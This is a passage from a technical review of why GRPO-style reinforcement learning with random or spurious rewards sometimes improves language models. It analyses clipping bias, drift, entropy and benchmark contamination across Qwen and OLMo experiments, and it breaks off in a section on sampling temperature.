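Drift and bias also build up at different rates. Suppose each update moves a model one unit left or right at random, plus 0.05 units to the right. After 100 updates, the random moves have typically carried the model about 10 units from its start, and the bias has moved it 5 units to the right. After 10,000 updates, drift typically accounts for about 100 units and bias for 500. In a short run, drift can hide a real bias or make an unbiased rule look biased, and it takes many runs to tell them apart.

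### A checker that can't tell right from wrong

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does when the checker makes mistakes. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the checker rewards, let FPR be the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and let

J = TPR − FPR.

If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then on average

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

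where t is training time, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. A perfect checker has J = 1, so errors become rarer. An inverted checker has J = −1, so they become more common. A coin toss, whatever its odds, rewards right and wrong answers equally often, which makes J zero and leaves p where it is.

When J is positive, its size affects only how fast the model learns. For example, a checker that rewards 55% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has J = 0.05. When half the answers are wrong, the model learns at a twentieth of the speed it would with a perfect checker, but in the equation, the error rate still eventually falls to zero. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python programming tasks, using a checker with artificial errors. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

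The equation describes the average update and leaves out clipping and the scatter around that average. At J = 0 it therefore predicts no systematic improvement, but it doesn't rule out drift. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies of random reward agree on one exception to this analysis: a strong pretrained prior can override it.

J measures only whether a reward separates right answers from wrong ones. A checker that rewards short answers has J = 0 if right and wrong answers are short equally often, but it still teaches the model to write short answers. To cover such cases, we need an equation for traits other than correctness.

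### Traits that change by chance

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take one from evolutionary biology. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. In their version, the population consists of a model's possible answers. Let s be an answer's score on some trait, such as 1 if it contains Python code and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be the average score, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

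ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term, called selection, is positive if probability shifts from answers without the trait to answers with it. The second term measures changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for any trait determined by the text alone, such as whether an answer contains code, because the update doesn't change the text of a given answer.

A trait can spread even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers, but each prompt mentioned an answer suggested by another person. In a separate test after training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, but not if they had been right 10% or 25% of the time. Estimates of the selection term, added up over training, came within 0.033 of the measured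 change in every condition.

Soubki and colleagues did not test the equation on random reward, so applying it there is an inference. If the coin tosses are independent of the answers and the learning rule has no bias, each answer is as likely to gain probability as to lose it, at least to first order in the learning rate. The expected covariance between ω and any trait is then zero, but in a single update the covariance is almost never exactly zero.

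Suppose five of the eight answers in a GRPO group contain code, and coin tosses give reward to four of these five and none of the other three. The rewarded answers have an advantage of +1 and the rest have −1, so the average advantage is +0.6 for answers with code and −1 for answers without. The update therefore makes code more common. With a fair coin, the opposite tosses are just as likely and would make code rarer by about the same amount.

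The same tosses also change the average length, layout and accuracy of the model's answers, by amounts that depend on which answers happened to be rewarded. A model can therefore acquire a noticeable habit from random reward, but with an unbiased rule there is no reason to expect the same habit in the next run.

### How clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens

The best-studied source of bias is clipping, which GRPO takes over from PPO. A round of training works as follows.

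1. The model answers a batch of questions, and the trainer records the probability that the model gave to each token it produced.
2. The trainer splits the batch into parts and makes one update for each part. After the first update, the model's probabilities no longer match the recorded ones.
3. For each token in the next part, the trainer computes q, the token's current probability divided by its recorded probability.
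4. With a limit of 0.2, the token adds min(q·A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2)·A) to the objective. Here A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any q outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range.

If A is positive, this quantity stops growing once q exceeds 1.2, so the reward no longer pushes the token's probability up. If A is negative, it stops growing once q falls below 0.8, so the penalty no longer pushes the probability down. Neither limit blocks changes that move the probability back towards its recorded value.

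A token with a recorded probability of 0.02 therefore gets no further upward push above 0.024, although a single large update can overshoot that point. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Shao and colleagues use this second case as their worked example. The table also shows how much a token's logit (its value before the softmax) must change for its probability to reach each limit, if the other logits stay fixed.

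| Recorded probability | Upper limit | Lower limit | Logit change to upper limit | Logit change to lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 | +0.19 | −0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.68 | Out of reach | −0.98 |

With random reward, a token's advantage doesn't depend on how far earlier updates have moved the token's probability, so rewards and penalties cancel on average while q is between the limits. Above the upper limit, only penalties count, so the average update lowers the token's probability. The opposite happens below the lower limit, where only rewards count.

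A token with probability 0.85 can reach only the lower clipping limit, so clipping can only push it up. A token with probability 0.02 can reach both limits, but the upper one takes a smaller change to reach, so clipping tends to push it down. Overall, probability moves from unlikely tokens to likely ones. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, and the process repeats.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping causes random reward to strengthen behaviour that a model already favours after pretraining. If that behaviour also tends to produce right answers, accuracy rises even though the reward carries no information about correctness. They report that clipping increased the probabilities the model gave to the answers it generated during training, as expected if their argument is right.

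### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the improvement, removing it should make the improvement disappear. Shao and colleagues removed it from their random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in three ways. They either switched it off in the code, enlarged the parts of each batch until one part held the whole batch, or shrank the batch to the size of one part. The last two methods leave only one update per batch, so q is always 1 and never reaches a limit.

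The run with clipping improved by about 21 points, while the runs without it showed no robust improvement over 650 steps. Further unclipped runs with other random seeds were very unstable. Some improved a great deal and others got worse, as expected from unbiased drift.

Of the three methods, only turning off clipping in the code changes clipping alone. Enlarging the parts or shrinking the batch also changes how many updates the model makes per answer, or how noisy they are. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in June 2025, but proposed clipping bias as the explanation in their revised abstract of February 2026.

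Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same model and training questions and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and declined in some runs with it. They also tried stricter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs for each. Some of these runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 whatever the limit.

So both groups saw unclipped runs that improved. They disagree about whether unclipped runs improve on average, and about how reliably clipped ones do.

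### Algorithms without clipping

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms. RLOO subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers in its group, and uses the difference directly, with no clipping and no division by the standard deviation. REBEL compares pairs of answers and adjusts the policy so that the change in the log-probability of one answer relative to the other matches the difference in their rewards. Neither rule pushes the policy in a consistent direction when the rewards are assigned by coin toss.

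GRPO improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one random seed and worsened it with another. By itself, this pair of results looks more like drift than a consistent bias. RLOO, like REBEL, left performance flat, which is odd because an unbiased rule still drifts. GRPO may have moved the model more because it divides by the standard deviation, which roughly doubles the advantages when the coin is fair, although common optimizers cancel much of any change in scale.

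The drift may also have been small because of the settings. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues used one-fifth the learning rate of Shao and colleagues, limited answers to 1,024 tokens and trained on a different set of questions. These differences make it hard to compare scores between the two studies, though they don't explain why GRPO moved the model but RLOO didn't.

Oertell and colleagues also tested GRPO on a two-armed bandit whose arms were equally good on average. GRPO favoured whichever arm it was more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, did not. This is better evidence of bias because a bandit has no language, prompt format or benchmark that could confound the result.

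The clipping rule accounts for the direction. Suppose two options start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For moderate changes, only the unlikely option can reach its clipping limits, 0.12 and 0.08, which correspond to 0.88 and 0.92 for the likely option. The average update pushes the likely option up when its probability is below 0.88 and down when it is above 0.92. The upward push starts after a smaller logit change (0.20 rather than 0.25) and is about 40% stronger at 0.88 than the downward push is at 0.92. Both differences favour the likely option. If both options start at 0.5, the pushes are symmetrical and the bias disappears.

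Division by the standard deviation can't produce this preference, because each answer's expected advantage is still zero.

### Is the bias large enough to matter?

Chen and colleagues accept that clipping is asymmetrical, but argue that the effect is too small to teach the model anything. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected about one token in 1,000 on average, and never more than two in 1,000.

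They then derive a bound on the clipping correction, which is how much the upper limit changes an answer's contribution to the objective. With their settings and 4,096-token answers, the unclipped part of the contribution is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. The calculation treats the several updates per batch as one idealised update and assumes that every token has a probability of at least one in a million.

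This comparison is weaker than it looks because it measures size but not direction. Under random reward the unclipped part averages to zero, while a correction that always points the same way keeps adding up. If every answer pushed the policy along the same line, a correction 17 times smaller than the noise would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 290, answers, and training uses hundreds of thousands. In practice, answers to different questions affect different tokens, so their corrections don't all add up this way. The bound therefore doesn't settle the question, and the runs without clipping are better evidence for their view.

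### Clipping lowers entropy

Chen and colleagues found one consistent effect of clipping. Under random reward, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

The rise needs no bias. To leading order, they show that the expected change in entropy from an unclipped update is proportional to −η²Φ, where Φ depends on how uneven the policy is. For two options with probabilities β and 1 − β,

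Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) log(β / (1 − β)).

This is positive when β is between 0.176 and 0.824, so entropy tends to fall if the policy is fairly even and to rise if one option already dominates.

We can check this with β = 0.9, where the entropy is 0.33 nats. Raising the likely option's logit by 1 gives a probability of 0.96 and an entropy of 0.17, while lowering it by 1 gives a probability of 0.77 and an entropy of 0.54. The average entropy is then 0.35, slightly higher than at the start, so drift alone tends to make a confident policy less confident. Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for 500 training questions and found it negative for 358 of them, which agrees with the rise in entropy they saw without clipping.

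*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the two limits. The upper limit lowers entropy by restricting how far rewards can raise the probability of unlikely tokens, while the lower limit raises entropy by restricting how far penalties can reduce it. In random-reward runs on a small Qwen model, the upper limit had the stronger effect when both were set to 0.2, so entropy fell. With only the lower limit in place, entropy rose.

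Their proof requires that one token has most of the probability at each position, as is typical of a pretrained language model. In a Qwen model with three billion parameters, a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps of ordinary training. When Park and colleagues trained a freshly initialised network, whose policy was nearly uniform, on random reward, its entropy stayed roughly constant. So the direction of the bias depends partly on the clipping rule and partly on the probabilities the model learned in pretraining.

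The proof also simplifies the optimizer, so Park and colleagues tested the effect directly. They gave four copies of a model the same first update, then a second update with neither limit, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. The lower limit alone raised entropy by about 0.0005 nats, and the upper limit alone lowered it by about 0.0016 nats. This test used real rewards, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to random ones.

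These results show that clipping moves a language model in a consistent direction under random reward, towards what it was already likely to write. The remaining dispute is about whether this makes its answers better.

### Does lower entropy improve answers?

Sharpening makes a model more confident in its most probable answer, which improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and reduces it on the others. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. Squaring both numbers and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the right answer's probability to 0.84. If the right answer had started at 0.3, the same operation would lower it to 0.16.

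Several groups have trained models for low entropy on purpose. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) minimised entropy token by token and reported substantial gains in reasoning without a checker. Gao and colleagues (2025) did something similar using a single question without an answer, and Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for its own low-entropy answers. These rewards are not strictly uninformative, because they favour confident policies over hesitant ones, but the results show that a model can gain accuracy from a signal that contains no answer key.

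Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple curve to many training runs with ordinary rewards,

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are positive constants. On this curve performance rises as entropy falls, but it can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. A model that becomes certain too early therefore stops improving.

Park and colleagues go further and propose that the main effect of random reward may be to lower entropy, and that lower entropy then changes how models reason. But they found that random reward lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, whereas Shao and colleagues saw large gains in accuracy mainly in Qwen-Math. So lower entropy can't be enough on its own to improve accuracy.

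Falling entropy doesn't seem to be necessary for accuracy to improve, or enough to improve it. In some of Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping, accuracy and entropy both rose. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping on past AIME problems, which are harder for it, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated with little improvement over 20 passes through the data.

The results are similar with ordinary rewards. Park and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on real rewards and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Removing the upper limit kept entropy higher, which affected the variety of the model's answers much more than how often they were right. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while its average accuracy per attempt rose only from 38.0% to 38.2%.

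### Strong and weak models

Chen and colleagues propose that a model's strength on the training questions determines whether it improves with random reward, which could explain the gains if clipping doesn't. They tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained on answers from a stronger reasoning model. With random reward and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, its gains were comparable to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

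The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, although it belongs to the family in which Shao and colleagues found the effect. The distilled Llama and QwQ-32B both improved steadily early in training on the AIME problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trouble with. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither the Qwen family nor contamination can fully explain the effect.

Their reward-misalignment model is an attempt to explain this pattern. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are right. The model measures how strongly the rewards favour right answers by taking each right answer's reward minus the group's average reward, and adding up these differences. A perfect checker gives a total of n(G − n)/G. The "damage" is the amount by which random reward falls short of this total, and it has mean n(G − n)/G and variance n(G − n)/(4G).

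For a group of 16 answers, the numbers are as follows.

| Right answers out of 16 | Total with a perfect checker | Average damage from random reward | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

Chen and colleagues infer that strong models suffer less damage and less random variation. This fits their observation that runs starting near 70% accuracy were smoother than runs starting near 50%.

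The formula is symmetrical, though, so a model that gets two of 16 answers right suffers the same damage as one that gets 14 right. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second result, which separates the damage by type of mistake. For a strong model, more of the damage comes from groups where the coin leaves more right answers unrewarded than wrong answers rewarded. This is partly because a strong model has few wrong answers for the coin to reward.

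The misalignment model can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it would rise. In every row, the average damage equals the total from a perfect checker, so the average push towards right answers under random reward is zero whatever the model's strength. Explaining a rise still requires a bias in the update rule or the second-order effect of drift that Mao and colleagues describe.

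### An experiment that separates the accounts

The explanations make different predictions about the average over many runs from the same starting model.

| Account | Average change with clipping | Average change without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens good habits | Accuracy rises | No change |
| Strong models improve with or without clipping | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Drift with no systematic effect on accuracy | No change | No change |

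The most direct test is therefore to switch clipping off in the code, change nothing else, and compare the averages. Both groups ran versions of this test and reached opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a difference in prompts may partly explain the disagreement. Their prompt told the model to put its answer in a box, and they say the earlier study's prompt didn't. However, Shao and colleagues describe a default prompt that includes this instruction.

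Having too few runs is a more likely problem. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the averages of two conditions with six runs each has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a true difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 16 runs per condition, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and the experiment would detect a 10-point difference about 80% of the time. The researchers would also have to choose the final training step in advance, because picking each run's best checkpoint would make random fluctuations look like gains.

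If clipping turned out to matter, a second comparison could test whether it works by lowering entropy. One set of random-reward runs would keep only the upper clipping limit, which lowers entropy, and another would keep only the lower limit, which raises it. A rise in accuracy in the first set alone would support the entropy explanation, and a similar rise in both would count against it.

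## Why do some models improve under random reward and others do not?

Whether random reward works through clipping or drift, it shifts probability among answers that a model already gives, so the pretrained prior should matter a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether the important part of that prior is memorised test questions, skill at the task, or a useful habit such as writing code.

### Reasoning in code

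Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers a mathematics question by writing a short Python program and predicting its output, without being able to run it. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. It appeared in 65% of the model's answers before training and in more than 90% after training on spurious rewards. Accuracy rose along with code use. Llama and OLMo models either wrote no code or were less accurate when they did, and Shao and colleagues saw accuracy drop when spurious rewards made code more common.

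This fits the clipping explanation, because code was already the model's usual method. But a switch to code can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain under random reward. Suppose every answer without code was wrong. The model's starting accuracy of 49.4% then came entirely from the 65% of answers with code, so 76% of those were right. At that rate, raising code use to 90% would bring accuracy to 68.4%, a gain of 19 points.

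In a less extreme case, where 60% of answers with code and 30% of the others were right, the same switch would add only 7.5 points. The rest of the gain would have to come from better answers within each style. The correlation over time is also weak evidence of a cause, since any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

### Memorised test questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains mainly to contamination. It tests for this by giving a model the first 60% of each problem and checking whether the model reproduces the rest word for word.

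| Test | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

On MATH-500, 53.6% of Qwen's continuations also contained the correct answer, although the model was shown only part of each question. For Llama the figure was 2.4%. Qwen completed no problems from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which appeared after its release, so it had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in training. Chen and colleagues note that, in its technical report, the Qwen team acknowledges possible contamination because the training and validation sets of the MATH dataset are so similar.

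Contamination alone doesn't show that random reward works by bringing back memorised answers, so *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeats the training on RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic expressions. Only correct reward steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these. Random reward made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while inverted reward quickly damaged the model. The paper concludes that mathematical strength can't explain the earlier gains, since a strong model should also have improved on uncontaminated problems.

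That conclusion assumes that the model is strong on the clean problems, which is doubtful. These problems are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and Qwen2.5's accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. A model that is good at competition problems can still be poor at long calculations. A better control would use new problems on which the model starts with about the same accuracy as on MATH-500.

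### A circuit for retrieving answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the network. They copied internal activations from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on spurious reward into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement carried over. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

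To test this, the experimenters restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on questions they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. On LiveMathBench it stayed at 70%. In another test, they weakened 50 neurons in layer 19, but only for prompts that a detector flagged as looking memorised. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. With the neurons weakened, the model got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector flagged none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions.

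These layers clearly matter more for some benchmarks than for others, but the evidence that they hold memorised answers is weaker. Yan and colleagues class a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what they want to show. When they tested the original model on the leaked MATH-500 questions, it got 78% right, so it could often answer them before training. A bigger problem is that restoring the weights hurt accuracy more on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, even though the completion test found almost no sign that Qwen had memorised MinervaMath.

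The interpretation may be right, but the targeted test reversed only 15% of the newly correct answers. Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly with spurious reward, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that better formatting or existing ability explains this gain.

### Skill at the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that random reward helps when a model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. They call this existing ability model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles, including KOR-Bench, a test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Both models had high pass@k on two parts of KOR-Bench, Operation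 and Counterfactual, and showed no sign of having seen the questions in training.

| Test | Alignment, according to the paper | Qwen, before and after random reward | Llama, before and after random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Strong for Qwen, weak for Llama | 40.8% → 57.5% | 32.5% → 26.8% |
| KOR-Bench Operation | Strong for both | 27.2% → 53.6% | 60.4% → 69.2% |
| KOR-Bench Counterfactual | Strong for both | 17.2% → 30.8% | 86.4% → 87.2% |
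| KOR-Bench Logic | Weak for both | 8.0% → 6.8% | 28.8% → 23.6% |
| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | Weak for both | 45.2% → 32.7% | 38.6% → 32.1% |

The gains on Operation are good evidence that a model can improve without having memorised the test. Correct reward still did much better, raising Qwen to 82.4%.

The case for skill as the deciding factor is weaker. Qwen's accuracy fell on BBH, where it started at 45.2%, and rose on Counterfactual, where it started at 17.2%. Ordinary accuracy does not separate these cases, though pass@k may. Qwen also gained 8.7 points on SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles that Wu and colleagues class as weakly aligned. The gain they report on MATH-500 also differs from the result of Shao and colleagues, who found that random reward did little for Qwen2.5-7B. Wu and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit and report one score for each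 combination of model, test and reward.

A model that is already good at mathematics doesn't necessarily improve under random reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3, the 2025 successor to OLMo 2, on 100 mathematics prompts with rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400. Its entropy also fell slightly, so it became slightly more certain while becoming much less accurate. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points.

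The choice of training prompts also mattered. When Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on 10,000 mixed prompts, entropy jumped and all three scores collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on 100 mathematics prompts, but after training on 10,000 prompts from everyday chatbot conversations, it hardly improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. These two sets of prompts differ in subject and in how often each prompt is repeated, so the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible.

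Clay and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow set of prompts strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, which helps only if the model's usual reasoning is right. This explanation fits Qwen but is hard to reconcile with an OLMo model that was already getting 86% right.

### Random reward as a contamination check

If random reward improved models only by eliciting leaked answers they had memorized, developers could use it to test for contamination. The developers of OLMo 3 searched their mid-training data for text from their evaluation benchmarks and removed the matches. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a preprocessing error caused the first version of this filter to miss SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark. A second check that doesn't rely on matching text would therefore be useful. According to Clay and colleagues, the OLMo 3 report found that random reward did not raise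 the model's evaluation scores.

That result is what one would expect from clean data, but using random reward to check for leaked data can produce both false positives and false negatives. Mao and colleagues trained a late mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 3 with random reward on newly generated arithmetic. Its accuracy started at 30% and rose by more than ten points in four of eight runs, reaching 90% in the best one, although those particular test problems could not have been leaked. A contaminated model could also pass the check if its updates happened to lower its accuracy. A rise under random reward is therefore a reason to look for leaked data, but doesn't prove that there is any.

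### Tests on synthetic arithmetic

Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 of them for testing. The models could not have memorised the answers to these problems, but they may have trained on similar ones, since OLMo 2's mid-training data included problems in the style of GSM8K. Mao and colleagues then trained 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 with correct and with random reward.

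The model's development can be divided into three stages: "dormant", when neither correct nor random reward helps much; "receptive", when only correct reward does; and "autodidactic", or self-taught, when random reward can too. At the end of pretraining, accuracy started at 2.5%, and correct reward raised it by 79.5 points on average, while random reward raised it by 4.3. After five billion tokens of mid-training, accuracy started at 13.5%, and random reward raised it by 26.8 points on average.

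Mao and colleagues propose using random reward to measure a model's "reachability", meaning how far further training could improve it. But the average change was erratic across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding ten points at only three of them.

### The same answers and rewards for two models

Chen and colleagues proposed that accurate models benefit from random reward because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. To test whether anything about a model besides its accuracy matters, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from five billion tokens into mid-training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and they trained both checkpoints on each set 16 times, without clipping or a KL penalty.

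| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain in points | Runs that rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 8 / 7 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 6 / 9 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 12 / 4 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 13 / 2 |

(The last column comes from counting the individual scores that Mao and colleagues list. Where the counts sum to 15, one run ended where it began.)

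The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the checkpoints. This result is compatible with the analysis by Chen and colleagues, which concerns models that train on their own answers, but it shows that the quality of those answers can't be the whole explanation.

The statistical support is modest, since only one of the six comparisons that Mao and colleagues planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When both checkpoints trained on the pretraining checkpoint's answers, the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy changed by an average of 13.6 points, whether up or down, compared with 1.8 for the pretraining checkpoint.

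Even that result depends on which part of the output is scored. These models often answer a question and then make up another one, and the main scoring program may pick up a number from the second question. Mao and colleagues also tried a scorer that ignores everything after the new question begins. With it, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training one at 14.5%, which reverses their order. The pretraining checkpoint then lost more than ten points in 10 or 11 of its 16 runs, depending on the set of answers used, so it did respond to random reward. The mid-training checkpoint gained more than ten points in 8 of 16 runs with either set of answers and never lost that much.

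### Training on meaningless prompts

Mao and colleagues also varied the training prompts for a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which started at 20.5%. Every condition except the last kept the instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. They always tested the model on real arithmetic problems.

| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best run | Gained more than 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
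|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Arithmetic questions with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt included the instruction, random tokens could lead to a large improvement, even though the prompt contained no problem to solve. Without the instruction, every score stayed close to its starting value. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that information in the prompt helps determine the effect of random reward.

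The instruction made large changes possible, but it didn't improve the model on average. With random tokens and the instruction, mean accuracy ended three points below where it started. Results were even worse with real arithmetic questions, where accuracy fell in 25 of 32 runs.

The instruction has a much clearer effect on the size of the changes. Accuracy moved by more than ten points, up or down, in 16 of 32 runs with the instruction and in none of the runs without it. The two sets of random tokens were not quite comparable, because the set without the instruction also excluded digits and words such as "answer". Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. It started at about 44% and ended anywhere from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction, but stayed between 43% and 51% without it.

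### Best runs and low starting scores

Mao and colleagues plot the best run from each checkpoint, and much of the three-stage pattern depends on that choice. Selecting runs by accuracy adds information about correct answers that the reward didn't contain. The best of eight runs gained an average of 37.5 points on arithmetic across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, while the average gain across all runs was 3.7. Of the 96 runs, 39 improved and 56 got worse.

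A mean gain can be misleading when a model starts near zero, because its score has far more room to rise than to fall. Suppose random updates are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of a correct answer by 3. A model that starts at 13.5% then ends at either 76% or 1%, for an average of 38%. Its mean gain is 25 points, close to the 26.8 that Mao and colleagues measured from the same starting score, although it was no more likely to improve than to get worse. Under the same updates, a model that starts at 86.5% would lose 25 points on average, which may be part of the reason OLMo 3 did so badly on GSM8K.

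Mao and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 on Python programming and on questions about invented facts given in the prompt, and the results support the same explanation. The table shows average scores for mid-training checkpoints trained with random reward.

| Task | Checkpoints | Mean starting accuracy | Mean final accuracy | Mean of the best runs | Runs that rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 12 | 18.5% | 22.2% | 56.0% | 39 / 56 |
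| Programming | 4 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 13.4% | 10 / 6 |
| Invented facts | 4 | 54.3% | 29.0% | 69.1% | 5 / 27 |

The best runs improved on all three tasks. But on invented facts, where the checkpoints started near 50%, accuracy fell by 25 points on average. Mao and colleagues define reachability by expected performance, so the average run matters here, not the best one. By that standard, a method that lowers accuracy this much is a poor measure of how far training could improve a model.

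Some findings stand despite both objections. In 15 of the 96 arithmetic runs, the model ended at 50% or higher on problems it had not seen, and choosing the best run can't create a capable model if training never produced one. So random reward can occasionally lead to large gains without leaked answers. These 15 runs gave correct numbers but mostly did not use the requested format, and all scored below 50% when the scorer required that format.

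The effect of the instruction also holds up, because both groups started at the same accuracy and Mao and colleagues counted every run. But this effect is on how much the model changed, not on whether it improved.

The best evidence of a consistent upward drift in OLMo 2 comes from the mid-training checkpoint trained on its own stored answers, which improved in 13 runs and got worse in two. Starting from a low score makes rises larger than falls, but it doesn't make them more frequent if drift is symmetrical. If each run were equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time in a single combination, and about 3% of the time in at least one of the four. Since no one planned this test in advance, it needs repeating.

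Qwen2.5-Math-7B is harder to explain by either objection. It started near 50%, where it had as much room to fall as to rise, and Shao and colleagues saw consistent gains across several seeds. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B started almost as high in the random-token experiment with the instruction, but four of its eight runs rose and four fell. The prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's extra mathematical training makes random updates help more consistently. That training could have supplied the code habit, the memorised problems and the skill together, which is why they have been so hard to separate in experiments on this model.

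## What does a finished language model do when its options are equal or it has no task?

A finished language model keeps the probabilities it learned in training, and a program called the sampler uses them to pick each token. If nothing in the prompt favours an option, the choice depends on those probabilities and the sampler's rule.

### Temperature

The sampler divides each token's score z (its logit) by a setting called the temperature, T, before it applies the softmax:

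p(a) = exp(z_a/T) / Σ_b exp(z_b/T).

With two options, only the gap between their scores matters. The table shows how often the sampler picks the first option.

| Scores | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 and 2.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Tie |
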